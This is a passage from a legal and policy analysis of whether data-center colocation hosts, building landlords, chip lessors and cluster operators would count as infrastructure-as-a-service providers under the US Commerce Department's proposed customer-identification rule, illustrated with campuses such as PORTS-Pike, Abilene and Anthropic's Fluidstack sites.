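A company other than the colocation host often provides internet transit, the paid carriage of traffic to and from the rest of the internet. Equinix lists its dependence on third parties for internet connectivity among its business risks. If a customer signs with a carrier directly, the host supplies only the cable to the carrier's equipment. Smaller hosts often include transit in their price, which makes it easier to argue that they provide a network.

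For that claim to succeed, the product must also be something "with which" the customer can run its own software. The government's best argument is that the whole contract is one product. The internet link then supplies the network, and the customer runs software "with" the package because its servers would be useless without it. But this reading would also cover home broadband, because a subscriber gets a network connection and can run any program on a computer they already own.

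Commerce's own estimate also counts against the claim. Its upper figure includes telecommunications resellers, which sell network capacity, but Commerce doubted that most of them resell IaaS products. If network capacity alone were enough, Commerce should have expected nearly all of them to qualify.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) made a related objection about virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt customers' internet traffic. It argued that a VPN doesn't let anyone deploy software and so falls outside the definition's text, even if Commerce's reference to "proxy services" seems to include it. The objection is stronger for a colocation host's internet link, because a VPN customer at least uses the provider's servers. If Commerce accepted the objection and dropped proxies from its examples, the network-based argument for covering hosts would lose most of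 its support.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the proposal rests, restricts the president's power to regulate the transmission of information. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that covering content delivery networks and similar services would breach that limit. A host that became an IaaS provider solely by carrying traffic could also raise this objection. The objection is less certain to work against identity checks, which burden the flow of information without blocking any particular message.

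### What data-center operators told Commerce

Trade associations criticized the proposal's scope at length but said little about data-center hosts. Eleven of them, including the i2Coalition and the US Chamber of Commerce, signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024). Neither the letter nor CCIA's separate comments mention colocation. Although the i2Coalition's members include data centers, it used its 39 pages of comments to defend blogging platforms, VPNs, content delivery networks and domain name services.

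The i2Coalition presumed that "direct providers" of IaaS are companies that own and operate "the facilities and equipment" for processing and storage. In colocation, one company owns the facility and another owns the equipment, so neither would be a direct provider. This test can't be right, because it would also exclude a GPU cloud that rents out its own chips from a leased hall. Heim, Fist and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), where they focus on suppliers of AI computing power that "own and operate data centers". Both groups seem to have had in mind a large cloud company with its own buildings.

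The coalition's other remark is less favorable to hosts. It argued that Commerce had counted the wrong firms, and that the definition better matched an industry code with more than 17,000 entities. That code includes companies "primarily engaged in providing infrastructure for hosting or data processing services", which could describe a colocation company. The coalition cited the code to show how many firms the rule would burden, but the code might include firms the coalition had not defended.

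Judging by the coalition's account, supporters of a broad rule did not ask for it to cover colocation either. The coalition says the Motion Picture Association wanted to cover web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processing, among other services, but its list does not include data-center hosts.

The Data Center Coalition, which represents data-center owners and operators, did not sign the joint letter. Web searches found no comment from Equinix or any other colocation operator, though the official docket may contain one. It is unclear whether Digital Realty or the Data Center Coalition filed separate comments.

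Operators had a good deal at stake. If colocation counted as infrastructure as a service, Equinix, a Delaware corporation according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, would have to find out which customers of its American business were foreign. Operators' apparent silence most likely means that they thought the rule plainly did not concern them, though they may also have preferred not to ask a question whose answer could bind them. Either way, the silence is weak evidence of what the definition means, and it gave Commerce little reason to clarify it.

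### Cases from a bare cage to a GPU cloud

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely Commerce and the courts would be to reach each answer on the proposed text.

| Arrangement | Does the host sell an IaaS product? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cage, with cross connects only | No | 95% |
| Cage with remote hands | No | 90% |
| Cage with internet transit or virtual connections from the host | No | 85% |
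| Cage where the host also runs the operating system | Probably not | 60% |
| Cages and bare-metal servers from the same host | Yes for the servers, no for the cages | 95% for the servers, 90% for the cages |
| Cage rented to an American GPU cloud | No, but the tenant does | 95% |

**Remote hands** is the industry's name for host staff who reboot a server, swap a failed drive or plug in a cable when the customer asks. The definition includes "managed" services, but a technician who follows a customer's instructions has not supplied the machine. The main risk is spare equipment. If the host lends a server while the customer's own is under repair, the host is providing processing for as long as the loan lasts, even if it charges nothing, because the definition includes free offerings. A host that kept a pool of spare accelerator servers for a large customer could become an IaaS provider by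 lending them.

**The host runs the operating system.** The customer owns the accelerators, but the host installs the system software, holds the administrator passwords and may also decide which jobs run where. The earlier example of a foreign company with 10,000 accelerators in Texas fits this description. The preamble's wording supports coverage in such cases, but the regulatory text weighs against it.

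Whether the definition excludes the host's service depends largely on how much control the host has over the machines. If the customer can take back the passwords, wipe the machines and reinstall everything, the host resembles a maintenance contractor, and exclusion is perhaps 75 percent likely. If the host runs a hypervisor and gives the customer virtual machines, exclusion is less likely. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* treats that role as the mark of a cloud provider, and the definition names virtual machines as an example. But it is unusual for a cloud provider to create virtual machines on the customer's own hardware, so the odds of exclusion are still close to even.

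**Bare-metal servers in the same building.** A host that rents out even a few of its own servers is an IaaS provider. The definition applies to each product separately, so the host's identity checks would cover accounts for those servers but not for its cages. A customer who rents both would go through the checks for the server.

The duty to report training runs could extend to some colocation. In the Department of Commerce's summary, it covers any dealing between a provider and a foreign person that could enable the training of a covered model, and the dealing need not involve an IaaS product. Read literally, the summary would require a company that rents out a dozen servers in Chicago to report a training run by a foreign customer who only colocates with it in Dallas. A competitor that sold only colocation would not have to report the same run, because it would not be an IaaS provider.

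Commerce probably did not intend that result. The proposal is about access to computing as a service, and in its worked example of training in a third company's facility, the facility's owner has no stated duty. But nothing in the example suggests that the owner was an IaaS provider for some other reason. There is perhaps a 65 percent chance that a mixed host could ignore its colocation customers' training. The question matters only if the government regains authority to require training reports.

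The tenant can be a GPU cloud. Pilz and Heim list this as a standard arrangement, and an industry expert told them that Microsoft Azure frequently uses colocation when it expands into new regions. The tenant owns the chips and rents them out, so the duty to identify users falls on the company that knows them. The i2Coalition noted that even an infrastructure owner that sells through resellers may have no reason to hold the end customers' payment or contact details. A colocation host is further removed from those customers.

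A foreign tenant may not have to check its customers. Suppose a Singapore company ships accelerators to a cage in Virginia, runs them from Singapore and rents them to customers around the world. The machines operate in the United States, so they are a US IaaS product, but the duty to check customers falls only on US persons. Commerce counts anyone "located in the United States" as a US person. It is doubtful whether having servers there, but no office or staff, makes a company "located" in the country.

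If a company that rents out its own accelerators from a US colocation site is not a US person, it is not a US IaaS provider. It is not a foreign reseller either, because that requires an IaaS account with an American provider, and a contract for a cage is probably not such an account. Nobody would then have to identify the people who rent the accelerators. Commerce could close that gap by treating the host's internet link as an IaaS product. This is one reason to be less sure that hosts fall outside the IaaS definition if they sell transit than if they supply only a cage and a cable.

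## Wholesale leases and campuses built for one tenant

A colocation host serves many customers and sells them connections as well as space. A company that trains frontier models usually needs whole buildings, so its landlord has no other tenants to connect it to. Wholesale leasing therefore avoids most of the network questions that colocation raises. However, Order 13984 requires rules for identifying foreign lessees, and a data center tenant is a lessee in the ordinary sense of the word, which raises the question of whether those rules would cover it.

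### Powered shells, turnkey halls and build-to-suit campuses

A powered shell, the simplest thing a data-center landlord can rent out, is a building with electricity and fiber connections but little inside. The tenant installs the cooling, racks and computers. A finished or "turnkey" hall has working power and cooling, so the tenant only has to bring in its racks and connect them. A build-to-suit campus is made for a tenant that has already committed, and can consist of either kind of building. The table shows what the landlord and tenant each usually provide, though contracts vary.

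| | Powered shell | Turnkey hall | Build-to-suit campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Landlord the building, tenant the interior | Landlord | Tenant, or landlord to the tenant's specification |
| Who pays for construction | Landlord for the building, tenant for the interior | Landlord, which recovers the cost through rent | Landlord and its lenders, relying on the signed lease |
| Who installs power and cooling equipment | Landlord the main power supply, tenant the cooling | Landlord | Either, by contract |
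| Who operates the building | Mostly the tenant | Landlord or tenant, by contract | Landlord or tenant, by contract |
| Who owns the building when the lease ends | Landlord | Landlord | Landlord, unless the tenant has bought it |
| Who brings the computers | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |

SB Energy, a SoftBank company that started out developing solar farms, is building both a turnkey hall and a build-to-suit campus in Texas. The law firm Milbank (2026) describes the turnkey hall, in Austin, as a 50-megawatt data center with a single tenant on a "triple-net" lease, meaning the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The tenant, a SoftBank affiliate, has signed for 15 years at an expected total rent of about $2.5 billion, according to the prospectus quoted in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026).

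At 1.2 gigawatts, the build-to-suit campus in Milam County is 24 times as large. OpenAI (2026) announced the lease in January. Morrison Foerster (2026), which advised SoftBank, describes a partnership that combines OpenAI's data-center design with SB Energy's construction. OpenAI therefore decides much of what the buildings contain without owning them.

Companies use these labels loosely. Nvidia calls its Ohio project with SB Energy a "land, power and shell" deal, which sounds like a powered shell. But *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SB Energy's filing describes "primarily closed loop, air-cooled systems", so the landlord apparently expects to supply cooling too. The difference probably doesn't matter for the IaaS definition, since neither chillers nor walls are computing resources.

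### Why landlords rent out buildings and not computers

The main reason is that lenders will finance a data center before it is built if a reliable tenant has committed to a long enough lease. *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025), an industry guide by the law firm Orrick, describes financing built on "stable revenue streams from long-term leases with high-credit tenants". A building can earn rent for decades, but accelerators lose much of their value in a few years. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Broadcom-backed chip leases run for five years and some of its power and facility agreements run for 20. A landlord that also supplied the chips would have to replace them about three times during a 20-year lease.

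The tenant also gains from separating the building from the chips. Anthropic's filing describes a strategy of securing "data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". The company uses four families of chips, and it can commit to a building now and choose which chips to install when the building is nearly ready.

Chips also cost far more than buildings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports about $15.2 billion of construction debt for five Anthropic sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $11 million per megawatt. The debt for a little over one gigawatt of chips is $34.5 billion, about three times as much per megawatt.

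Because of that difference, a contract's price is good evidence of what it includes. The Austin rent is about $3.3 million per megawatt per year. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, NVIDIA expects each generation of its systems for the Ohio campus to cost $150 billion to $200 billion. If that figure refers to the first 4.25 gigawatts, one generation costs $35 million to $47 million per megawatt. Filling the Austin hall once at that price would cost about $2 billion, which is most of the rent for all 15 years. The rent therefore almost certainly excludes the chips, although the tenant's plans for the hall are not public.

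Tax law gives some landlords a further reason to keep computing services out of their building leases. Digital Realty and Equinix are real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that pay little or no corporate income tax on profits they distribute to shareholders, as long as most of their income comes from real estate. Rent for equipment counts as real-estate income only if the equipment accounts for no more than 15 percent of the rent under a lease. If a REIT earns more than 1 percent of a property's income from services that landlords don't customarily provide, none of the rent from that property counts. A REIT can still sell computing through a taxable subsidiary.

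These economic reasons for leasing a building instead of buying cloud computing are ordinary in the industry, and they would apply even if nobody had proposed customer checks for cloud companies. A developer's decision to lease is therefore not evidence that it wants to avoid the rule.

### The order's "lessee or sub-lessee"

The best textual argument for covering landlords rests on the word "lessee" in Order 13984. The order requires Commerce's rules to set out how providers verify a foreigner who is a "lessee or sub-lessee of these products or services". People rarely call a cloud customer a lessee, and "sub-lessee" is even more clearly a word from property law. The order also lets the Secretary exempt "any specific type of Account or lessee", which suggests that some lessees have no account. Courts try to give each word in a legal text some effect, so a government lawyer could argue that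 if "account" already covers every cloud customer, "lessee" must cover someone else, most obviously the tenant of a data center.

But the phrase "these products or services" refers to IaaS products. A building's tenant leases an IaaS product only if the building itself meets the definition, so the argument is circular.

The word "lessee" also makes sense even if it doesn't refer to buildings. The order's introduction mentions leased servers, and companies do lease physical servers for fixed terms, sometimes under contracts very different from an online account. A sub-lessee would be someone who gets those servers through a middleman. The Department of Commerce seems to have read the words this way, because it quoted them in the passage of its notice that explains why American resellers count as providers, and that passage doesn't mention landlords.

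The order's purpose supports the same conclusion. Commerce wanted to trace attackers who switch between rented servers, and a tenant cannot leave a gigawatt campus quickly. The argument from purpose is weaker for AI training, because a foreign developer could do everything that worried the Biden administration from a leased building. But the 2023 AI order added the training reports without changing the definition of an IaaS product, so the concern about training does not broaden the meaning of "lessee".

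A landlord that supplies more than a building could weaken the case that its lease falls outside the IaaS definition. The high-speed network that links accelerators is as much a part of an AI cluster as the chips are. If the landlord owned the network's switches and included them in the rent, it would be providing a network in a much fuller sense than a colocation host that runs a cable to a carrier. The lease would probably still fall outside the definition because the tenant would run its software on its own servers, but this would be less certain. A rough estimate is a 3 percent chance that Commerce and the courts would treat the lease of a bare building as an IaaS product, and 25 percent if the landlord also owned the network between the racks.

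### PORTS-Pike in Ohio

PORTS-Pike is a planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that SB Energy would "build, own and operate the data center under a 20-year lease to OpenAI". Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity, has an option on a further 3.75 gigawatts, and will be the site's only supplier of AI chips. The campus is a good test of the definition because so many parties contribute something that OpenAI needs.

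The chain starts with land, which is not an IaaS product. SB Energy is leasing part of the land from the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a request for help with federal permits, describes about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site.

The plans include about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired electricity generation. SB Energy does not expect to own or operate the gas plants, according to its prospectus as quoted in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). According to Cape Fear Advisors, a SoftBank affiliate would run them for a vehicle owned jointly by a Japanese state-bank entity and the US Department of Commerce, although SB Energy has no agreement with any government body about them. If electricity counted as a fundamental computing resource, the Commerce Department, which wrote the IaaS proposal, would partly own a supplier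 of such a resource.

SB Energy then leases the buildings to OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* reports that OpenAI signed 17 leases in August for about 8 gigawatts. A draft term sheet that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November allows up to 17 buildings, so each lease probably covers one building of roughly 470 megawatts. The county would exempt each building from real-property tax for 15 years in return for other payments, totaling $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17.

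Nvidia's announcement names SB Energy as the data center's operator, while Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes OpenAI as building and operating the "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data center full of its systems. Both can be true if SB Energy runs the power and cooling and OpenAI runs the computers. In that case, SB Energy provides no processing, and its leases are not IaaS products.

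Nvidia's guarantee does not change this, because a promise to cover OpenAI's payments does not provide OpenAI with computing. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers up to $105 billion in lease and power payments. StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus* explains that the obligation begins only when each building is ready for service, and that Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI became insolvent or missed its payments.

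Whether the chain contains an IaaS product depends on who will own the chips. Nvidia expects revenue from each generation of hardware at the site, which suggests that it will sell the chips, but it has not named the buyer. If OpenAI buys them, the chain contains no IaaS product, because OpenAI will be running its own computers in a rented building. If a finance company buys them and leases them to OpenAI, that lease is the first link that might qualify. ChatGPT users don't rent a computer on which they can install their own software, so what OpenAI sells them generally isn't an IaaS product.

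Hardly any of this has been built yet. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy plans to open the campus in phases from 2028 to 2032, and OpenAI can end leases if certain milestones slip. SB Energy had no data centers in operation when it filed its prospectus at the end of August.

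### Abilene in Texas

OpenAI is also the main user of a campus in Abilene, but there it rents computing capacity, not a building. Crusoe, a data-center developer, built the campus and leases it to Oracle, reportedly for 15 years. Oracle fills the buildings with Nvidia accelerators and sells OpenAI the use of them through its cloud business. The plan was for eight buildings with about 1.2 gigawatts of power. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and in September OpenAI announced that the campus was running on Oracle's cloud.

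The first IaaS product in this chain is Oracle's service to OpenAI. Crusoe's lease to Oracle is a building lease, like SB Energy's in Ohio. Crusoe also runs a GPU cloud and is an IaaS provider for that business, but the definition applies to each product separately, so this does not change the status of the Abilene lease. The companies have not published the full contracts, but their public statements are enough to classify the arrangement because Oracle describes what it sells OpenAI as cloud computing.

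OpenAI is an American company, so Oracle would not have to verify its identity or report OpenAI's own training. If a French AI laboratory replaced OpenAI in Abilene, Oracle would have to verify the laboratory's identity. If the government also regained its authority over training reports, Oracle would have to report any large training run the laboratory planned. If the same laboratory replaced OpenAI in Ohio and bought its own chips, SB Energy would have neither duty.

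### Anthropic's Fluidstack campuses

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would spend $50 billion on American data centers with Fluidstack, a London-based company that develops and runs AI computing sites. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes this as the first major build-out that Anthropic had undertaken directly and not through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. Epoch AI has traced the financing of five sites:

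| Site | Developer | Capacity | Construction debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Joint venture including Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Joint venture of Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

At each site, a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data center and owns it. Fluidstack leases the finished building from the project company, and Anthropic leases it from Fluidstack. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. None of the leases between the project companies and Fluidstack is an IaaS product.

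Anthropic is therefore a sub-lessee in the strict property-law sense, which makes these sites the closest real match for the order's wording. That wording still doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic subleases a building and gets the chips from another source. A finance vehicle called AI XPV Platform buys racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

Besides passing on a lease, Fluidstack sells Anthropic what Epoch AI calls "deployment and operating services". According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's filing lists Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of development and operations services and refers to chips in dedicated facilities "operated on its behalf". Fluidstack's role resembles that of a colocation host that runs the operating system on a customer's machines. Fluidstack supplies the building and the labor, but Anthropic obtains the processing from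 AI XPV Platform.

Public descriptions do not make clear how much Fluidstack controls. If its staff install racks, replace failed parts and follow Anthropic's instructions, its service has perhaps a 75 percent chance of falling outside the definition. The chance would be much lower if Fluidstack also supplied storage servers or the network between the racks, because it would then be providing a resource named in the definition. AI XPV Platform's lease of the chips is the first contract in the chain with a strong case for being an IaaS product, though it raises the separate question of whether leasing out hardware is enough to meet the definition.

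Which company signs the contract also matters. Fluidstack's parent is British, but the name Fluidstack USA I Inc. suggests that this subsidiary is incorporated in the United States, which would make it a US person. If its services qualified as an IaaS product, it would have the duties of a provider.

These campuses are further along than the one in Ohio. Anthropic's filing reports that the first data center under its direct-leasing approach began operating in 2026. Epoch AI reports that deployment of the TPU racks has begun and that lenders are expected to release the money for them in about 16 stages. Macquarie (2026) also announced a venture with Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build data centers and lease them to Anthropic for long terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's filing also includes plans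 to set up its own data centers.

Anthropic leases data center capacity and also buys ordinary cloud computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts from TeraWulf in Kentucky and a cloud agreement with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX is selling an IaaS product and TeraWulf almost certainly is not, even though Anthropic could train the same model at either company's site.

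### How a change of tenant changes the answer

In each of these chains, the building lease falls outside the US definition of IaaS. Whether anyone later in the chain provides an IaaS product depends on who supplies the chips and to whom.

| Campus | Building lease | Supplier of the chips to the AI developer | First IaaS product in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTS-Pike | SB Energy to OpenAI, 20 years | Not announced | None, if OpenAI buys the chips itself |
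| Abilene | Crusoe to Oracle, reportedly 15 years | Oracle | Oracle's cloud service to OpenAI |
| Fluidstack sites | Project companies to Fluidstack, then Fluidstack to Anthropic | AI XPV Platform | Possibly the chip lease; less likely Fluidstack's services |

Size has little to do with whether a company is an IaaS provider, as a small project near PORTS-Pike shows. SOAR AI has leased an industrial building about 25 miles away in Chillicothe, where it plans to run 4,096 AMD accelerators for a customer. The landlord had not yet handed over the building in late November. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that this first order will draw about 10 megawatts. The customer is buying computing, so SOAR would very likely be an IaaS provider and need a customer identification program. SB Energy would not, although it has about 800 times as much contracted capacity.

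A change of tenant can also change whether a company in the building must identify its foreign customers. Nvidia says that if OpenAI stops using PORTS-Pike, the capacity could go to another tenant, such as a cloud provider. If SB Energy gave a cloud company the same lease it gave OpenAI, the new tenant would rent out accelerators in the building and have to identify its foreign customers, but SB Energy's position would not change.

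Some contracts already provide for such a switch. At Lake Mariner, Google has guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent and can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. Google would then be selling an IaaS product if it rented out machines in the building through its public cloud, but not if it used the building only to train its own models.

The Austin hall is the most likely to have a foreign user, because the tenant is an affiliate of SoftBank, a Japanese company. SoftBank also owns Graphcore, a British chip designer whose American engineering headquarters are on the same campus. If the affiliate runs its own chips there for its own research, the chain contains no IaaS product, and SB Energy has no duty to find out who controls its tenant. If the affiliate is a US person and rents the chips to outside customers, it becomes an IaaS provider. Supplying them to another SoftBank company might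 have the same effect, because the definition has no exception for services within a corporate group. SB Energy's prospectus identifies the affiliate's parent and gives the rent, but a regulator would need to know how the affiliate uses the chips.

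## Leased chips, bare-metal servers and dedicated clusters

A landlord that supplies only a building provides no processing, so its lease almost certainly falls outside the definition of an IaaS product. When an AI developer uses accelerators owned by another company, that company has supplied the processing. The definition clearly covers the arrangement if the owner also runs the machines, but coverage is much less certain if the owner is a finance company that bought the chips and leased them out.

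### Renting a whole cluster

The definition explicitly includes bare-metal servers and doesn't limit the size or length of a rental. A developer that rents 50,000 of them for five years, on a site with no other customers, is therefore buying an IaaS product, as is someone who rents one server for an afternoon.

The definition expects an IaaS consumer to control the operating systems, storage and applications, so it doesn't help a provider to object that a customer on this scale has too much control. The customer installs the operating system, runs its own scheduler and may have specified the network between the machines, but the provider still repairs the hardware and can rent it to someone else when the contract ends.

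SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, sells computing on this scale. Its prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes "Cloud Services Agreements" that give Anthropic access to capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, but either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore take the capacity back within about three months and use it for its own models, such as Grok 5, which it was training at Colossus II when it wrote the prospectus.

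Even if SpaceX ran the operating system and the scheduler, Anthropic would still run its own training code. The service would look a little more like a platform, which the definition might not cover, but there is perhaps a 90 percent chance that it would remain an IaaS product.

Google has a similar contract. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Google could terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to deliver access to Nvidia chips by September 30. Both contracts give access to hardware that SpaceX keeps, which is very close to Commerce's description of IaaS in the preamble.

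Anthropic is leasing capacity from Akamai, an American cloud and content-delivery company, for work that runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), according to DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic*. The US definition of IaaS doesn't mention accelerators, so Akamai is very likely selling an IaaS product.

The type of chip matters more for training reports. Developers use ordinary processors to prepare training data and to run the simulated tasks used to train models. A foreign developer could rent those processors from one company and accelerators from another for the same training run, and Commerce did not explain whether both companies would have to report it.

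According to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*, Anthropic also signed a $45 billion compute agreement in August 2026 with Nscale, a GPU cloud based in London, and the companies were reportedly discussing another of the same size. In a compute agreement, the seller normally supplies working machines, so the first deal is probably for an IaaS product. If Anthropic brought its own chips, Nscale would be closer to a colocation host.

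Nscale's duties would also depend on which of its companies signed the contract and where the machines are. An American subsidiary would be a US IaaS provider, but a British company running the same cluster in Europe would not be, even though its product would meet the IaaS definition. Because Anthropic is American, no provider in these deals would have to verify a foreign customer or report Anthropic's own training.

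### Leasing chips from a finance company

On December 1, 2026, SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of GPU systems and related equipment. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo manages the lessor, which will buy the equipment in batches for data centers that SpaceX selects. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, in the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026), describes these terms from a SpaceX filing.

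SpaceX pays 15 percent of the cost of each batch of equipment before the lessor buys it. It then repays the other 85 percent in 19 quarterly installments, with interest at about 8.28 percent. At the end of the lease, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum. The lease does not cover power, buildings or staff. SpaceX has signed the contract, but the first batches of chips are not due until the first half of 2027.

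News reports give several figures for what is probably one deal. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) presents the lease as larger than a $44 billion financing that Apollo and Goldman Sachs had already arranged. The $44 billion is most likely the borrowed part of the same lease, since 85 percent of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion.

Read literally, the definition fits this lease well because the lessor offers SpaceX a product that provides processing, and SpaceX can run any software on it. The order's mentions of leased servers and a "lessee" also apply much more naturally to leased chips than to leased buildings.

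The context, however, suggests that SpaceX's arrangement is not IaaS. The order describes IaaS customers as avoiding the cost of maintaining and operating servers, but SpaceX will pay for the power, the buildings and the staff. The preamble's description of a consumer that "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" doesn't fit SpaceX either, since SpaceX will install and run the machines.

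The definition's account of "unmanaged" services also suggests that the lessor isn't covered. Even in an unmanaged service, the provider is responsible for keeping the product available. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, calls the arrangement a "hell-or-high-water" lease, a finance term for a lease under which the customer must keep paying whatever happens to the equipment. A lessor on those terms normally makes no promise that the chips will work. The argument isn't conclusive, because the definition includes managed and unmanaged services but doesn't expressly exclude other kinds.

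There is also a good argument that this contract is a loan. SpaceX makes a down payment, repays principal with interest, and then gets the chips for a nominal price. If it leaves early, it owes the outstanding balance and a further charge. American commercial law generally treats a lease as a secured loan when the lessee cannot cancel and can buy the goods for a nominal price at the end. On that view, SpaceX is buying servers on credit, and the Apollo vehicle is financing the purchase. There is perhaps a 20 percent chance that Commerce and the courts would treat such a lease as an IaaS product.

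A lease is harder to classify if the chips go back to the lessor, because the lessor keeps a real interest in the machines and has to find another user for them after a few years. The chance that the definition covers the lease rises to perhaps 40 percent, and rises further if the lessor also replaces failed parts. AI XPV Platform's five-year lease of TPUs to Anthropic is more likely to be covered if Anthropic must return the racks than if it can buy them cheaply.

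If the proposal covered chip lessors, a lessor that supplies a cloud provider could have to deal with the identities of that provider's foreign customers. Under the proposal, a provider need not verify an American customer unless a foreign beneficial owner joins the account or the customer resells part of it to a foreign person. If SpaceX rented Apollo-financed chips to a French laboratory, both SpaceX and the lessor would have to deal with the laboratory's identity. The Department of Commerce would let an American reseller adopt its supplier's identification program by agreement, but here the reseller, SpaceX, would know the customer and the lessor would not.

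Whether the lessor is an IaaS provider matters more when a foreign developer leases chips for its own use. Suppose a French laboratory leases $5 billion of accelerators from an American finance company and runs them in a leased building in Texas. The landlord is not an IaaS provider, so the finance company is the only supplier that might have to identify the laboratory.

### Selling chips and leasing them back

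In a sale and leaseback, a company that already has chips sells them to an investor and leases them back. xAI raised money this way. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 public offering, lists three leases under which an xAI subsidiary rents computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners and its affiliates. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, and the subsidiary had paid $2.8 billion of that by the end of April 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the rest. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

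*Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* (JBizNews, 2026) names the subsidiary as CTC and reports that a vehicle called Valor Compute Infrastructure bought $5.4 billion of hardware and leased it back, with $3.5 billion of financing from Apollo. It also reports that CTC kept operational control of the chips. This is plausible because the prospectus mentions "sublease, and access agreements" with Valor alongside the equipment leases, and Valor would need such agreements if its equipment stood in buildings that xAI controlled.

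SpaceX records two of these transactions, from November 2025 and January 2026, as "failed" sale-leasebacks, meaning that they do not count as sales for accounting purposes. SpaceX therefore keeps the chips on its books and records the money it received as debt, which stood at about $9 billion at the end of March 2026.

Accounting rules don't determine what an IaaS product is, but in this case they match what happened. CTC had the use of the chips both before and after the sale, and gained only cash. If the investor became an IaaS provider on signing, a developer could turn its own cluster into a cloud service without moving the machines or changing who can access them. There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that Commerce would read the definition this way. The result would change if the buyer also took over the machines and sold their use back to the developer, because the developer would then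 be an ordinary cloud customer.

Under a strict reading, the definition of an IaaS product could cover an arrangement within xAI more readily than what Valor provides. If CTC holds the chips and lets another xAI company train models on them, one entity is supplying running computers to another, and the definition has no exception for corporate groups. This would have little practical effect as long as every company involved is American.

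### Hiring another company to run the chips

A developer can also own its accelerators and pay a specialist to operate them. The specialist does not have to be the data-center host. It may send staff to a third company's building or administer the machines remotely.

The legal question and the odds are the same as for a colocation host that runs the operating system on a customer's machines. The operator's service has perhaps a 25 percent chance of counting as infrastructure as a service if the developer can take back the passwords, and close to an even chance if the operator gives the developer only virtual machines.

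A developer that owns 20,000 accelerators but needs only 12,000 this month might let its operator rent out the rest. The outside users would then be buying an IaaS product. Whether the developer or the operator is the provider would depend on who signs the outside users' contracts, but a developer that supplied the machines through the operator could also be a provider.

Some developers lease chips from one company and hire another as the operator. At Anthropic's Fluidstack sites, for example, AI XPV Platform leases the TPUs to Anthropic and Fluidstack provides operating services. The combined arrangement is very similar to a dedicated cloud cluster, but the lessor can argue that it operates nothing, and the operator can argue that it supplies no hardware.

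Commerce would have a good argument for treating the two contracts as one product if the suppliers belonged to the same group or sold the lease and the service as a package. The argument is weaker if the developer chose each supplier independently. Overall, the chance that at least one of the two suppliers is an IaaS provider is about 50 percent.

### When the customer owns part of the provider

Google is both a customer and a shareholder of SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* points out that a Google executive, Donald Harrison, has been on SpaceX's board since 2015. In another case, xAI gave a customer warrants, or rights to buy shares, that vested in proportion to the customer's payments.

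Neither kind of stake changes the classification, because Google and SpaceX are separate entities and one offers computing to the other. The rules on beneficial owners don't change it either, since they cover individuals who own or control the customer, not what the customer owns.

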